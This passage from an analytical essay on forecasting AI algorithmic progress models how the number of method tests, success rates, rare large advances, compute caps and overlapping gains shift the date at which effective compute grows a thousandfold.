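| Tests double, same success rate | 20% more each year | 2.3 months earlier | 4.6 months earlier |
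| Tests double, but only 2% of the extra ones succeed | 8% more each year | 1 month earlier | 1.9 months earlier |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because a laboratory presumably tests its most promising candidates first. For the same reason, halving the number of tests should reduce growth by less than the table implies. If the better half of the list contained 70 percent of the successes, the laboratory would lose only about 5 percent of growth a year.

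Large advances need tests too. If halving the tests also halves q, the thousandfold date comes almost three months later. A deeper cut could cause a much longer delay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that companies use to improve capabilities. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute this way. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress driven by AI's own research, by a year.

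Such a cap would leave the company with less than a quarter of its former research compute. If tests of published methods fell in proportion, and nothing else slowed, the thousandfold date would be about four months later. If all algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, it would be 17 months later. Larsen and Dean's estimate falls between these two figures, though it concerns a different milestone. Most of the effect would come from slowing the laboratory's own research, which contributes more progress in this calculation than published methods do.

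In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think a cap on AI R&D compute slows progress immediately, while a rule that laboratories use only older models for research has more of its effect later. They would ideally combine the two.

Automation may not double the number of tests even if it makes engineers much faster. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, experiments also need compute, and algorithmic progress is perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress. These figures imply that algorithmic progress becomes about 1.2 to 1.33 times as fast. If tests increased by the same factor, a laboratory that now tests 20 candidates a year would test 24 to 27.

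Ordinary methods would have to arrive in enormous numbers to produce a dramatic acceleration. Soon after GPT-5 came out, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speed-up. The median answers were 20 percent for the experts and 8 percent for the superforecasters. Assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent. The sample was tiny, and the answers are probably too low now because the survey predates the acceleration of 2026.

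In this example, tripling the speed would mean growth of about 1,700-fold (12³) a year. If each success gives a 1.2× gain, that would take about 27 extra successes a year, which would require about 545 extra candidates at the same success rate. Large advances, better data or improvements in post-training could produce the same growth with far fewer. Respondents to the survey thought post-training was the most likely of the possible sources to accelerate.

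### When gains depend on compute or overlap

The calculation so far assumes that a gain of 1.2× in a test is still 1.2× at frontier scale. Suppose instead that it grows by 5 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, and that the frontier run is a thousand times larger than the test. The gain becomes 1.2 × 1.05³, or 1.39×. If it shrinks by 5 percent each time, the gain is only 1.03×. Even a slight dependence on scale can therefore greatly change a small gain.

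Methods already in use would also change in value. If compute grew fourfold a year, and the gain from each of ten adopted methods grew by 5 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, their combined gain would grow by about 34 percent a year without any new discoveries. The historical trend already includes this contribution, which would disappear if training runs stopped growing.

Davidson uses made-up numbers to show how a company could remove this effect from its own figures. The company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have risen a little over threefold. The company then tries the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP and finds that the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, so the gain without any growth in compute is 2.5-fold.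 Davidson thinks companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and concludes that the correction is small. The correction could be much larger for a rate measured over a decade.

The estimate should be reduced because the gains from different methods overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments on the improvements made since the first Transformer, which would have been worth 3.55× together if their separate gains multiplied. In the main comparison, which used fitted scaling curves, the measured total was 1.33×, or 23 percent of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale. Comparing individual training curves instead gave 2.7×, or 78 percent. For all the changes since the LSTM, the main comparison gave 67 percent.

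Applying these percentages to the ordinary methods here reduces the yearly gain from 1.2× to between 1.04× and 1.15×. This correction is for gains taken from papers, where researchers often compare a method with an older or simpler design. If a laboratory tests each candidate against its current best recipe, it has already measured the gain after overlap, so the result needs no further reduction.

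### Which inputs have evidence behind them

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tested a year, N | 20 | Guess |
| Success rate, p | 5% | One of 19 changes in the Tencent replication, at small scale |
| Gain from a success, m | 1.2× | Typical size of measured gains in small models |
| Yearly chance of a large advance, q | 5% | Guess based on one clear past case |
| Size of a large advance, M | 50× | Extrapolated gain from the Transformer |
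| Yearly growth of G | 3× | Several estimates from finished models, with a wide range |

Of the inputs that have been measured directly, the success rate is the least certain, because Zhao and colleagues tested only 19 hand-picked changes in small models. But N, p and m affect the answer only through their product, which a forecaster can check against other evidence. In the small-model experiment that separated recipes from data, all public improvements to recipes added about 24 percent a year, close to the 20 percent assumed here. The inputs also can't all be much higher, because if a third of the 20 candidates succeeded, ordinary methods alone would contribute 3.4× a year, more than the whole measured growth of G.

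No similar check exists for large advances. If the Transformer is the only one since 2012, the true rate could be anything from one every two and a half years to one every five centuries. Of the inputs that concern untested methods, q affects the forecast most. Raising it from 1 to 15 percent brings the average thousandfold date forward by almost seven months, far more than any change in the earlier table.

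The overall growth rate of G matters even more. If G grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the thousandfold date comes 11 months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of this rate by almost a factor of ten. After the base rate, the chance of another advance comparable to the Transformer deserves the most attention.

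### Adding one named method

Take the hypothetical university optimizer from earlier, which cuts training compute by 30 percent in a billion-parameter model. The claimed gain is 1/0.7, or 1.43×. Independent tests of optimizers suggest keeping perhaps a third of this on a logarithmic scale, which leaves 1.13×. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a frontier developer ever uses the optimizer, and that 60 percent of such adoptions happen within three years. The chance of adoption in that time is 6 percent, and the expected gain is

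0.06 × ln 1.13 ≈ 0.007.

That brings the forecast date forward by one day. Even certain and immediate adoption would bring it forward by only two and a half weeks. The forecaster shouldn't add the one day, because the named optimizer is one of the 20 anonymous candidates already counted. Each candidate contributes 0.05 × ln 1.2, or 0.009, and this optimizer is slightly worse than average.

A method with a much larger possible gain should have its own scenario. Suppose a new architecture has a 20 percent chance of reaching frontier models with a gain of 5×. If it does so soon, the thousandfold date comes almost eight months earlier. Averaging would give a shift of a month and a half, which describes neither outcome. A forecast is more useful if it gives the date without the architecture, the date with it, and the 20 percent chance that the architecture succeeds.

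The date of adoption can matter as much as the size of the gain. Without the architecture, effective compute reaches the thousandfold threshold in 2.8 years. If the 5× gain arrives after two and a half years, effective compute passes the threshold immediately, but the method saves only about three months. It saves the full eight months only if it arrives within the first 2.1 years.

When developers release a frontier model that uses the architecture, the forecaster should raise the estimate of current effective compute and remove the separate scenario. Otherwise the forecaster will count the gain twice, once in the new model's scores and again as a future improvement.
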